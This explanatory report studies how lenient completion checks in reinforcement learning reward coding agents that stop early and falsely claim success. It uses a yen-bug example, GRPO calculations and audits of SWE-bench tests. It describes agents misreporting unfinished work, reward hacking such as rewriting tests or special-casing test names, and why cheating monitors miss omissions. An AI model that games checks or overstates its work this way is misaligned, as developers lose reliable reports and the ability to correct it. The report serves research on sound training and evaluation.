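# Weak completion checks in reinforcement learning and agents that declare success too early

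## How an agent ends a task and how training rewards the ending

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it can call a tool, for instance to run a command or edit a file, and it reads the result before choosing the next step. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A run, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the agent's last action.

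The agent decides when to end a run, and the check that determines its reward often covers only part of the task. An agent can therefore stop before finishing, report success, and receive the same reward as an agent that completed the task. Researchers study this under several names, including premature termination, false success and overclaiming.

### A bug in three files

Suppose an online shop's software shows amounts in Japanese yen a hundred times too small. The code divides every stored amount by 100, which correctly converts cents to dollars, but the yen has no cents, so ¥5,000 appears as ¥50. The mistake is in three files, which build the checkout page, the invoices and the refund notices. A developer asks a coding agent to correct yen amounts wherever customers see them.

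The agent searches the code for the division and finds it in all three files. It opens the checkout file, adds an exception for yen, and writes a short test of its own (a self-test) to confirm that 5,000 now comes out as ¥5,000. The self-test passes, and so do the shop's existing tests. Now the agent can open the invoice file or write a closing message. It writes that it has fixed the yen bug and that all tests pass, and the run ends. The tests do pass, but the invoices and refund notices are still wrong.

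According to the AI developer Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the software executes any tool calls in the model's output and feeds back the results. The first output without a tool call ends the loop and becomes the final answer. In the documentation's example, the model runs some failing tests, reads the files, edits one, and reruns the tests. Then, without any outside signal to stop, it closes with "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

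In other systems, the agent ends a task with an explicit action. The coding agent in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) calls a finish tool when it decides that the problem is solved. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, has the agent print an agreed phrase followed by its code changes. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes one signal that fires whenever the loop stops and another that fires only if the model marks the task complete. When Copilot works unattended and stops without marking the task complete, the software sends the model a message to continue, with a warning against declaring completion while steps remain. The software does not send this message if the agent marks the task complete too early, for example after finishing one file of three.

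Bugs similar to the yen bug occur in real sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents reported to developers with records of what they had done. One agent, working on a page that needed dropdown menus, updated a form and the code behind it, passed a build and reported "All changes are in place." The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text fields. Another agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the interface still requested 100 at a time. Both agents had made real edits. Of 435 sampled reports, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim, a figure that includes small slips as well as unfinished work.

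### What the reward depends on

Most training of this kind uses an outcome reward, a single score at the end of the run. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form for coding agents, which is 1 if the final code passes the check and 0 otherwise. Intermediate steps earn no separate reward. The reward therefore depends entirely on the completion check, meaning whatever determines after the run whether the task counts as done. Three kinds of completion check are common.

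For code, the check is usually a test suite. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a reward for passing every hidden test as standard. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has made the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and check that the change hasn't broken existing features. In the training tasks the researchers examined, pass-to-pass tests usually far outnumber fail-to-pass tests. If the shop's only fail-to-pass test covers the checkout page, the one-file fix earns a reward of 1.

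Where an agent acts on databases or apps, a script can check the final state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses two benchmarks that work this way. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the reward is 1 if the environment ends in the state the task specifies. AppWorld, which covers personal apps such as email and payments, runs programmed tests on the changes in state. If a task requires an airline refund, for example, the script checks whether the refund was made, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

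The remaining kind of check is a judge model, a language or vision-language model that looks at a run and decides whether it succeeded. Developers use judges when success is hard to reduce to a rule. A judge often sees the agent's closing message, which can sway its rating. Advani found that judges rated runs with confident completion language as more complete, regardless of what had happened. Training with a judge may therefore reward a false report of success. A test suite or state-inspecting script ignores the closing message, so it neither penalizes false reports nor rewards honest ones.

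A check can pass work that does not do the task, which is a false acceptance, or fail work that does, which is a false rejection. Here, a "lenient" check is one that often makes false acceptances. The same check can make both errors. For example, to save time, Together AI scored its training runs on a selected sample of tests with a five-minute limit, while the official evaluation allows thirty minutes. A patch that breaks only a test outside the sample would still receive a reward of 1, and a correct patch whose tests need six minutes would receive 0.

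Some developers also make the reward depend on how the run ended. Together AI excluded from learning every run that hit a limit on time, steps or text, so that only a deliberate submission could earn a reward. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on another coding agent, reports that about 20% of runs early in training exhausted their budget, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting. Roughly 24.3% of those runs had already solved the problem, so the developers began to score the code from runs that exhausted their budget, at half the normal reward. A bonus for submitting is a reasonable way to discourage agents from going on too long, but it leaves the check as the only safeguard against submitting too early.

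### How GRPO turns verdicts into training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for learning from these scores. The model attempts the same task several times (Together AI used eight), and the check scores each run. GRPO calculates a run's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the run's score and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the output from runs with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the output from runs with a negative one.

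Suppose four runs at the yen bug, scored once by a strict check that tests all three files and once by a lenient check that tests only the checkout page:

| Run | What the agent did | Strict check: score | Strict check: advantage | Lenient check: score | Lenient check: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed all three files | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B | Fixed the checkout page, claimed success | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
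| C | Edited the wrong function | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | Broke an existing feature | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

Under the strict check, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so training discourages the behaviour in run B. Under the lenient check, both figures are 0.5, and B gets the same push as A. The basic method applies that push to everything the model wrote during the run, including the useful search, the correct edit, and the closing message that came before the other two files had been touched. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) states that comparison within a group teaches something useful only if the reward ranks the runs reliably, a condition the lenient check does not meet.

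The training signal is also lost if all four agents stop after the checkout page and pass, because every score then equals the average and every advantage is zero. Wu and colleagues point out that agents learn nothing from a group with identical outcomes, so training on this task would not push them back towards the missing files either. Variants of GRPO change the size of the advantages but don't fix this problem. *SWE-Master*, for example, compares each run with the average of the others and skips the division, which would give A and B +0.67 each under the lenient check.

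### Stopping early, claiming success, tampering and being wrong

Several different faults can lie behind an unfinished task with a good score, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A premature stop ends a run while required work is undone and could still be done, even if the agent reports its progress truthfully. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen3.7-Max had a research task with several stages. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it produced a hypothesis, announced that it had completed the first stage, and ended with "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiments and did not claim to have run any. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts a stop as premature if the agent has not yet gathered enough evidence or tried to recover from an error. Stopping early to ask for outside help is right once the evidence shows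 that the obstacle requires it.

An agent makes a false success claim when it declares a task done, in a final report or status, and the task is not done. It can do this without stopping prematurely. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) ran agents on tasks that were impossible as written, such as answering questions from a document when the file reader was broken, or analysing a download that did not exist. The honest course was to report the obstacle. An agent that instead presented an answer as if it came from the document made a false claim, but its stop was not premature because more effort would not have helped.

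Tampering means interfering with the check or rigging the work so that it passes. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu lists common forms in code: rewriting a test so that it always passes, hard-coding the expected answers, exiting the program early, and altering the reward function.

Sincere misjudgement is a different kind of category because it concerns why an agent made a false claim. The agent may have misread the state of the task, or it may claim success out of habit. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents acting in physical or simulated spaces, found that some agents reported success after making no progress. It could not tell from their behaviour whether the model had misjudged the situation or was reporting success as its default way to end the task. In the AppWorld data, Advani found two agent designs that recorded "success" every time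 they finished, whatever the outcome, so their status field is useless as a self-assessment.

In the yen run, the agent stopped early and falsely claimed success, but there was no tampering. It is harder to tell whether the agent believed its claim. Its search had listed three files, which suggests it wasn't simply unaware of them, but it may have lost track of them by the time it wrote the report.

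### Comparing the work with the report

Xu and colleagues avoid the question of motive with a definition that rests on two yes-or-no judgements. One asks whether the record of the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The other asks whether the final report claims, or strongly implies, that it did. In their notation these are φ_exec and φ_report, each equal to 1 for completed and 0 for not completed. The pair gives four outcomes:

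| | Report says the task is done (φ_report = 1) | Report does not claim completion (φ_report = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Task done (φ_exec = 1) | True success | Unclaimed success |
| Task not done (φ_exec = 0) | False success claim | Honest failure |

A run is faithful when the two judgements agree, so an honest failure is as faithful as a true success. A run that used a substitute source can still be faithful if the agent clearly says so. They study the case φ_exec < φ_report, where the report overstates the work, and leave aside successes that the agent doesn't claim. They don't infer from a mismatch that the agent intended to deceive.

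*CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, counts both overclaims and underclaims. It also notes that some runs hit a budget limit before the agent makes any claim. These runs can't be placed in the table because nobody knows what the agent would have reported.

The training reward comes from the completion check, whose result can differ from both φ_exec and φ_report. For the yen run, φ_exec is 0 and φ_report is 1. The strict check gives that run no reward, but the lenient check gives it full reward, and training then strengthens the false success claim along with the work that was done properly.

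### Doing just enough for a guessed check

Fu focuses on a pattern of this kind, seen while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy tests along those lines, and declares the task done as soon as they pass. It does not tamper with the tests or the reward function. Fu connects the pattern with what OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call reward seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to get a high score, and a model can do this without reward seeking, or seek reward without hacking.

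A monitor that looks for cheating can miss an agent that stops too early. It searches the record for improper actions, such as an edited test or a hard-coded answer, and the yen run contains none. The agent searched the code, corrected the checkout file and tested the result, as a careful engineer would also have done. The evidence of failure is that it found two files and never opened them, and a monitor can detect that omission only if it has information about what the task required. If the agent states its guess about the grader in its written reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning can flag it. But an agent that has learned to stop after the first passing test need not write down any such guess.

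## When stopping early earns more than finishing

An agent can learn to stop early without reasoning about its grader. It is enough that, over many training runs, those that stop early earn more reward on average than those that continue. Whether they do depends on four numbers.

### The choice after the first passing test

Suppose the agent has corrected the checkout page but not the invoices or refund notices. The completion check accepts unfinished work like this with probability a, and correct work with probability t. Accepted work earns a reward of 1, and rejected work earns 0. If the agent continues, it finishes the job with probability q. Continuing carries a penalty of c, in the same units as the reward, whether or not the agent finishes.

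Stopping now earns a on average. Carrying on earns t if the extra work succeeds. If it fails, the work is still unfinished, and the simplest assumption is that the check accepts it as often as before. The average reward for carrying on is then

qt + (1 − q)a − c

and the gain over stopping is

q(t − a) − c.

Stopping pays when the gain is negative, which happens when a > t − c/q.

Suppose the check accepts 95% of correct work (t = 0.95), the agent has a 60% chance of finishing (q = 0.6), and continuing carries a penalty of a fifth of the full reward (c = 0.2). The threshold is 0.95 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.62.

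| How often the check accepts unfinished work (a) | Stop now | Carry on | Gain from carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.37 | +0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.53 | +0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

A lenient check shrinks the extra reward for finishing until a modest loss from continuing outweighs it. With no such loss, finishing would still earn more under a check that accepted 90% of unfinished work, but only by 0.03.

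On harder tasks, a less lenient check is enough to make stopping early earn more. If the chance of finishing drops from 60% to 30%, the threshold falls to 0.28, and stopping earns more under the check with a = 0.4. At a 90% chance the threshold is 0.73, so carrying on earns more even under the check with a = 0.7. False rejections, like leniency, make stopping more worthwhile. If the check accepts only 80% of correct work, the threshold in the original example falls to 0.47. When the chance of finishing is below about 21% (c/t), stopping earns more even if the check never accepts unfinished work.

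The calculation treats a run as one decision with fixed averages. A real run contains many such decisions, and the averages change along the way. Once the agent has opened and understood the invoice file, for example, it has less work left and is more likely to succeed. The agent doesn't need to know the averages, because training estimates them by trial and error, but it has to try both stopping early and finishing.

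### When further work can break a good result

The assumption that failed work is no worse than unfinished work is often too optimistic. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *ProCredit* that a wrong change can undo parts of a task that already passed. If the check accepts the failed result with a lower probability a′, the gain from carrying on falls by (1 − q)(a − a′). In the row with a = 0.4, the gain of 0.13 becomes a loss of 0.03 if the check always rejects the failed result (a′ = 0).

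The agent may also be unsure whether it has already finished. Let p be the chance that the work is already correct and b the chance that further work breaks it. If broken work passes as often as unfinished work, the gain becomes

(t − a)[(1 − p)q − pb] − c.

If the work has a 50% chance of being correct and continuing has a 20% chance of breaking it, stopping earns 0.01 more on average, even when the check accepts no unfinished work. Some early stopping is therefore sensible, and a reward that suppressed all of it would produce agents that keep changing finished work.

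In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to inspect its own picture, then either edit it or declare it done. When asked for four giraffes, the model drew four, counted three, and added another, which turned a passing picture into a failing one. The reward already included a 0.5 penalty for declaring a wrong picture done. To discourage needless edits, they tried adding a 0.5 penalty for editing a correct picture and a bonus for declaring a correct picture done. By their calculation, this lowered the confidence at which stopping breaks even from 100% to 50%.

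The model then learned to stop too soon. It declared 112 wrong pictures done, which accounted for all but four of its final failures, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79%. The comparison used only one random seed. Still, the verifier was the same under both reward schemes, so changing the rewards for stopping and editing seems to have been enough to change when the model stopped.

### Where the cost of continuing comes from

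Developers rarely set c directly. It comes from the measures they add to keep runs short, because long runs are slow and expensive.

Discounting is one of these. *Kimi Researcher*, Moonshot AI's account of training a research agent, describes a method in which each step of a correct run receives the final reward multiplied by a factor below 1, once for every later step. With a factor of 0.95, four extra steps reduce the credit for each step before them by about 19%, close to the 0.2 in the example.

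Other developers subtract a length penalty. In *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent can write a set number of tokens without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty on a successful run grows with the logarithm of the excess. The penalty in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another coding agent, counts thinking, tool calls, tool output, the final message and the number of turns. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that the agent finishes easy requests quickly and can work longer on hard ones. As a result, c is highest near the start of a run, when an agent that has found one quick fix decides whether to look for a second. The report also lists penalties for to-do items that the agent creates and leaves unfinished, which discourage stopping early.

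An agent that keeps working risks losing reward if it crosses a limit on steps, time or text. *FrogNano* gives half the reward for a solved task if the run hit a limit, much as *SWE-Master* does. Some methods for single answers are harsher. ThinkPrune, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it, gives zero reward to any response over a cutoff and lowers the cutoff as training goes on. For an agent near its limit, c is the chance of crossing the limit times the reward the agent would then lose.

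Moonshot AI and *FrogNano* apply their length penalties only to successful runs. Under a strict check, stopping early can't earn more than finishing, because unfinished work earns nothing and the penalty removes only a percentage of the reward for success. Under a lenient check, any accepted run counts as successful, so the one-file yen fix earns more than the complete fix because it is shorter.

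Penalizing longer runs can also do harm when the check is fairly strict. Ma and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld with and without a discount factor of 0.95. On hard tasks, discounting cut a mid-sized model's average run from 31.2 turns to 24.1, and its success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. They trace the loss to groups in which every run succeeded, where the shortest run received the highest average credit more than nine times in ten. The model therefore learned to take fewer turns even on tasks that needed more. The inequality for a single task does not capture this effect on other tasks. They did not measure what the agents claimed, so it isn't known how many of the shorter runs ended in a false report.

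*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a search task. A flat length penalty reduced the average run from 5.41 turns to 4.66, but success fell from 29.50% to 22.58%. One version of the paper's distillation method averaged 4.93 turns with 29.60% success, so runs can be shortened without lowering the success rate.

### An older problem with episode endings

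Well before language-model agents existed, researchers had studied rewards that lead an agent to end a task too early or too late. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) worked on imitation learning, where an agent earns a reward at every step for resembling an expert. The methods of the time implicitly gave zero reward once an episode had ended. Agents therefore prolonged episodes when the step rewards were always positive, because ending meant missing further rewards, and quit early when the step rewards were always negative, because ending avoided further penalties.

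Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing collects the reward for the first move twice. With the values in the paper, the detour earns about 1.06 and the expert's route 0.77, even though the backward step earns nothing. The researchers fixed this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of treating it as zero by default.

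*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) called the incentive to end an episode early "termination bias" and pointed out a limit of correcting it with a large reward for having ended. If an episode can end in several ways and only some complete the task, that reward may not teach the agent to tell them apart. A language-model agent is in this position whenever it finishes a run, because the same closing message can follow complete or incomplete work.

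### Random and systematic checking errors

The difference t − a in the inequality is a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, known as Youden's index, or J. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use it to connect findings from 58 studies of faulty checks in reinforcement learning. They write ρ⁺ for the rate of false acceptances and ρ⁻ for the rate of false rejections. In the notation used here, ρ⁺ is a and ρ⁻ is 1 − t, so

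J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ = t − a.

J describes training well when errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the work is correct. For example, a faulty server might record a pass for one failed run in ten, whatever the agent wrote. With random errors, correct work scores t on average and incorrect work scores a, so the gap between them, which the agent learns from, shrinks from 1 to J.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed that under GRPO, the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Correct answers therefore become more common if J is positive, the model drifts if J is zero, and incorrect answers take over if J is negative. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) showed that errors in the check multiply the size of the update by J times the ratio of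 the standard deviation without errors to the one with them. When half of an agent's runs are correct, the check with a = 0.4 gives updates about 59% as large as an error-free check would, and the check with a = 0.7 about 33%.

In Rad and colleagues' model, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, provided J is positive. The model compares right answers with wrong ones and includes no extra penalty for producing a right one. With such a penalty, c, the gain from carrying on is qJ − c, which can be negative even when J is positive. For example, the check with a = 0.7 has a J of 0.25, but stopping early still earns more. The model's result about random errors therefore does not carry over to an agent that is penalized for every further step.

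The result has limits even for single answers. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that random errors lower final accuracy when training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that more computation did not close the gap for two small models on school mathematics.

Systematic errors depend on what the agent did, so training can teach the agent to cause them. Suppose the yen check tests only the checkout page, and an untrained agent fixes one of the three files at random before stopping. A third of these unfinished runs pass. That is below the threshold of 0.62, so the agent does better by continuing. But training reinforces the one-file runs that started with the checkout page, and the agent learns to start there. The share of its unfinished runs that pass then rises from a third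 towards 1. Once it exceeds 0.62, stopping early becomes the better choice, even though the check hasn't changed.

An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out that random error rates stay constant during training, while systematic ones can change. In one of their experiments with deliberately faulty arithmetic checks, the false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. Gupta and Joshi, who adopt this distinction between random and systematic errors, add the condition that the agent must produce the triggering behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. Doing the tested part of a task first is an easy trigger to find, since any agent working through a list will sometimes do it by chance.

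Most of this evidence comes from single answers in mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checks on agents' multi-step work, so any claim about how well the distinction predicts the results of such training still rests partly on inference.

### What cancels within a GRPO group

A developer who knows that a check is lenient might try to correct for it by subtracting something from every reward. Under GRPO this has no effect. If every score r in a group becomes kr + m, with k positive, then the average becomes k times the old average plus m, and the standard deviation becomes k times the old one. The advantage is

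(kr + m − k·average − m) / (k·standard deviation) = (r − average) / standard deviation,

exactly as before.

Under the lenient check, the four runs at the yen bug scored 1, 1, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A textbook correction for faulty labels subtracts the false-acceptance rate, a, from each score and divides the result by J = t − a, where t is the rate at which the check accepts correct work. With a = 0.4 and t = 0.95, the scores become 1.09, 1.09, −0.73 and −0.73. These scores are right on average, since correct work averages 1 and incorrect work 0, but the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1.

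For this reason, El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the divisor with an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors. In one test on school mathematics, a small model reached 76.47% with no correction, 72.82% with corrected scores alone, and 79.12% with both changes. They interpret the drop to 72.82% as a sign that both changes are necessary. But correcting the scores alone should leave GRPO's update unchanged, so the 3.65-point drop more likely reflects variation between training runs, and the 2.65-point gain from the full method might too. The method also assumes that errors are random. It restores the size of the updates, but it doesn't separate a one-file fix from a complete one if the check gives them the same score.

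A penalty that differs between runs changes their advantages. Suppose the complete fix, run A, loses 0.2 for its extra length. The scores become 0.8, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +0.77 for the complete fix, +1.21 for the one-file fix, and −0.99 for each of the other two runs. Training still encourages both fixes, but it encourages the unfinished one more.

The effect is stronger when all four runs pass. If two complete runs each lose 0.2 to the length penalty and two that stop early lose nothing, the advantages are −1 for the complete runs and +1 for the others. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the penalty's size. Training on such a group therefore discourages finishing, however small the penalty. *FrogNano* avoids this case by discarding groups whose scores are identical before the length penalty, and applies the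 penalty only where some runs passed and others failed. In those mixed groups, a short, incomplete run that wrongly passes can still score higher than a longer complete one.

### Why a false claim costs nothing

The agent chooses what to report as well as whether to keep working, and the choice of what to report matters most when it has little chance of finishing.

Suppose the agent can't complete the task. If it says so, an outcome reward gives it 0. If it falsely claims success, it gets 1 when the check accepts the claim and 0 when the check rejects it. Its average reward for claiming success is therefore a, the probability that the check accepts a false claim. A false claim never earns less than an honest report of failure, and it earns more on average whenever a is above 0.

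In GRPO, a group of eight attempts at an impossible task might contain seven false claims of success and one honest report of failure. If the check rejects all seven claims, every score and every advantage is 0, so training does nothing to favour the honest run. If the check accepts one claim, that run gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven, including the honest one, get −0.38. A check that wrongly accepts one false claim in twenty will accept at least one in about 30% of such groups. Over a long training run, almost all the pressure on how agents report their results comes from the check's mistakes.

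The argument applies fully when the agent's report affects the verdict, as it can when a judge model reads the closing message. A test suite ignores that message, so an honest report neither raises nor lowers the reward. Training will probably still make claims of success more common, because most runs that really succeed end with one and nothing in the reward discourages the claim when the work is incomplete.

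An outcome reward also gives all failed attempts the same score, however much of the task the agent completed. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a request to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. One agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. Another moves the wake-up alarm and switches off one of the others before declaring completion. Both score 0. Their method separates the two attempts by rewarding each part of the task as the agent completes it. But the reward depends only on the alarms, so an agent that admitted leaving one on would score no higher than one that claimed to have finished. Favouring the admission requires scoring a detected false claim below an honest failure, either by penalising the claim or by rewarding the honest report.

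## How often tests and judge models accept unfinished work

Whether an agent gains by stopping early depends largely on how often the completion check accepts unfinished work. Researchers estimate this rate by auditing checks, which means collecting work that passed and looking for separate evidence that it is wrong. Most audits cover coding tasks, where an auditor can compare the agent's work with a fix that human developers wrote.

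### What the tests in SWE-bench leave out

Researchers have audited the completion check in SWE-bench more than any other. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems ("issues") from 12 Python projects. The agent reads an issue and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench then runs tests that came with the project's own fix. Two smaller selections are widely used. Lite has 300 tasks, and Verified has 500 tasks that software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Both are for evaluating agents, not training them.

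The projects' developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests can miss mistakes in a different fix. For example, one issue in the plotting library seaborn was a request for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test has missing values in both inputs. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that an IBM agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only x had missing values.

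To find wrong patches that had passed the original tests, the researchers had GPT-4o write more tests and ran each one on both the agent's patch and the fix the project had adopted. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were insufficient. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Altogether, 345 wrong patches had passed, 176 in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests exposed 262 of them, and the other 83 had passed because SWE-bench's software parsed test logs incorrectly.

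*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard. Its more aggressive search rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, compared with 105 for the *UTBoost* method. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

*SWE-ABS* first generates tests for the code that the reference fix affects. A model then writes subtly altered versions of that fix, and each version is classed as equivalent to the original or not by a majority of three model judgements. The system writes new tests to catch wrong versions that still pass. One issue in the web framework Django required code to convert a database password to text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that lacked the conversion still passed.

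Tests generated this way can be too strict if they require an incidental detail of the reference fix. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and corrected such tests in 53 of them. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15%.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, relied more on human judgement and found a lower figure. They studied passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the reference fix changed, so they first ran all of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a model write tests that would pass with either the agent's patch or the reference fix, but not both. These tests showed that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the reference fix.

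A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly right. They could not settle the other 51, usually because the issue did not specify the correct behaviour. For example, one patch let users save a figure in the plotting library matplotlib, but the reloaded figure had lost its link to the drawing canvas, and the issue didn't say whether it should keep that link. Counting only the certain cases, the researchers estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

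Project maintainers apply a broader standard. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they approved only 68% of human fixes that the projects had accepted. But some rejections concerned style or project conventions, so METR's figure is not a rate of false acceptance.

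### How much of the wrong work is unfinished

An early stop like the one-file yen fix would appear in these audits as an incomplete fix. Of 100 sampled patches that the stricter tests rejected, the *SWE-ABS* preprint classifies 35% as incomplete, while its conference slides give 29%. The slides describe these as patches that handle the primary case but miss related call sites or branches. Nearly half of the sample had logic errors instead. Multiplying the incomplete share by the overall rejection rate suggests that about 6–7% of passing patches were incomplete.

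Wang and colleagues' sample implies about 2%. Of the 77 patches, 6 were certainly partial fixes, while 11 broke an existing feature. Compared with the reference fix, the agents' patches more often made an extra change (21 cases) than left one out (4 cases). Most of the wrong patches that pass SWE-bench are therefore not incomplete. Both audits examined patches rather than full runs, so they can't show whether an agent that left a fix incomplete had noticed the missing part.

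These percentages are shares of accepted work, but the decision to stop depends on a, the share of unfinished work that the check accepts, which can be much higher. The 30 agents in *SWE-ABS* made 15,000 attempts at the 500 tasks. Of these, 3,959 failed the original tests, and another 2,184 passed them but failed the stricter ones. If all 6,143 patches were wrong, the original tests accepted about 36% of wrong patches. The same calculation with Wang and colleagues' estimate gives about 13%.

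In the yen bug example, an agent with a 30% chance of finishing does better to stop once a exceeds 0.28. The two estimates fall on either side of that threshold. But both are averages over all kinds of wrong patches, and the rate can rise during training.

SWE-bench's tests also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 27.6% of Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct fixes. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch in only 1 of the 27 issues they checked for this error. The problem is therefore probably concentrated in tasks that models often fail, where it adds to the incentive to stop early.

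### Searching for a wrong patch that passes

An agent attempts the same task many times during training, so one kind of wrong patch that passes the tests could be enough to teach it a bad habit. Rajan (2026) measured how many tasks accept at least one wrong patch in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and had it write up to three patches per task that were meant to pass without solving the problem.

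The first version of the paper reported that this worked on 14 of 49 Verified tasks (28.6%). Rajan then compared the passing patches with the reference fix, first by text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the tasks, every passing patch was identical to the reference fix or trivially different from it, which left 11 tasks (22.4%).

The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 57.8% of the tasks when it could see part of that fix, and on 32.0% when it could not. When both models saw part of the fix, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes. Sonnet 4 also succeeded on 2 to 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection for training agents. The count is a range because Rajan could not settle two tasks,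 for which the run had stored only excerpts of the patches.

Some of these patches pass by special-casing the tests. One detects the test functions and skips the fix only inside them, and another sets a database's security options only for the file names that appear in the test. A task that accepts such a patch may still reject an honest but unfinished fix, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would be rewarded for stopping early.

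### Checks that decide what an agent learns

Hidden tests supply the training reward in collections such as R2E-Gym and SWE-Gym. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that tasks enter such collections after only a check that the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. They audited SWE-Gym using patches from a small model that had not yet been trained on it.

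Rajan examined patches that had already served as training data. The developers of the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B trained it to imitate 5,016 runs on tasks from the SWE-smith collection. They had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared a sample of these patches with the reference fixes, and did the same for runs from R2E-Gym and Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces collection.

| Source of the passing patches | Evidence required to call a patch wrong | Share wrong |
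|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (Zhang and colleagues) | Two models call it wrong, and a script shows that it breaks something that worked before | 26.1% of 1,854 |
| SWE-smith (Rajan) | It differs from the reference fix on a case in the issue, and a model reviewer calls it wrong | 6.9% of 873 |
| R2E-Gym (Rajan) | The same | 5.4% of 485 |
| Open-SWE-Traces (Rajan) | It differs on a case in the issue, and two screening models and a stricter review call it wrong | 2.3% of 384 |

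The SWE-Gym rule excludes unfinished work like the yen fix. To count as evidence, a script must give the same result on the original code and the reference fix, and a different result on the agent's patch. A script that checks the invoices would show ¥50 on the original code and ¥5,000 on the reference fix, so it would not qualify. The 26.1% therefore covers only patches that did damage, and incomplete patches would add to it. Another 37.3% of the passing patches remained undetermined. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12.

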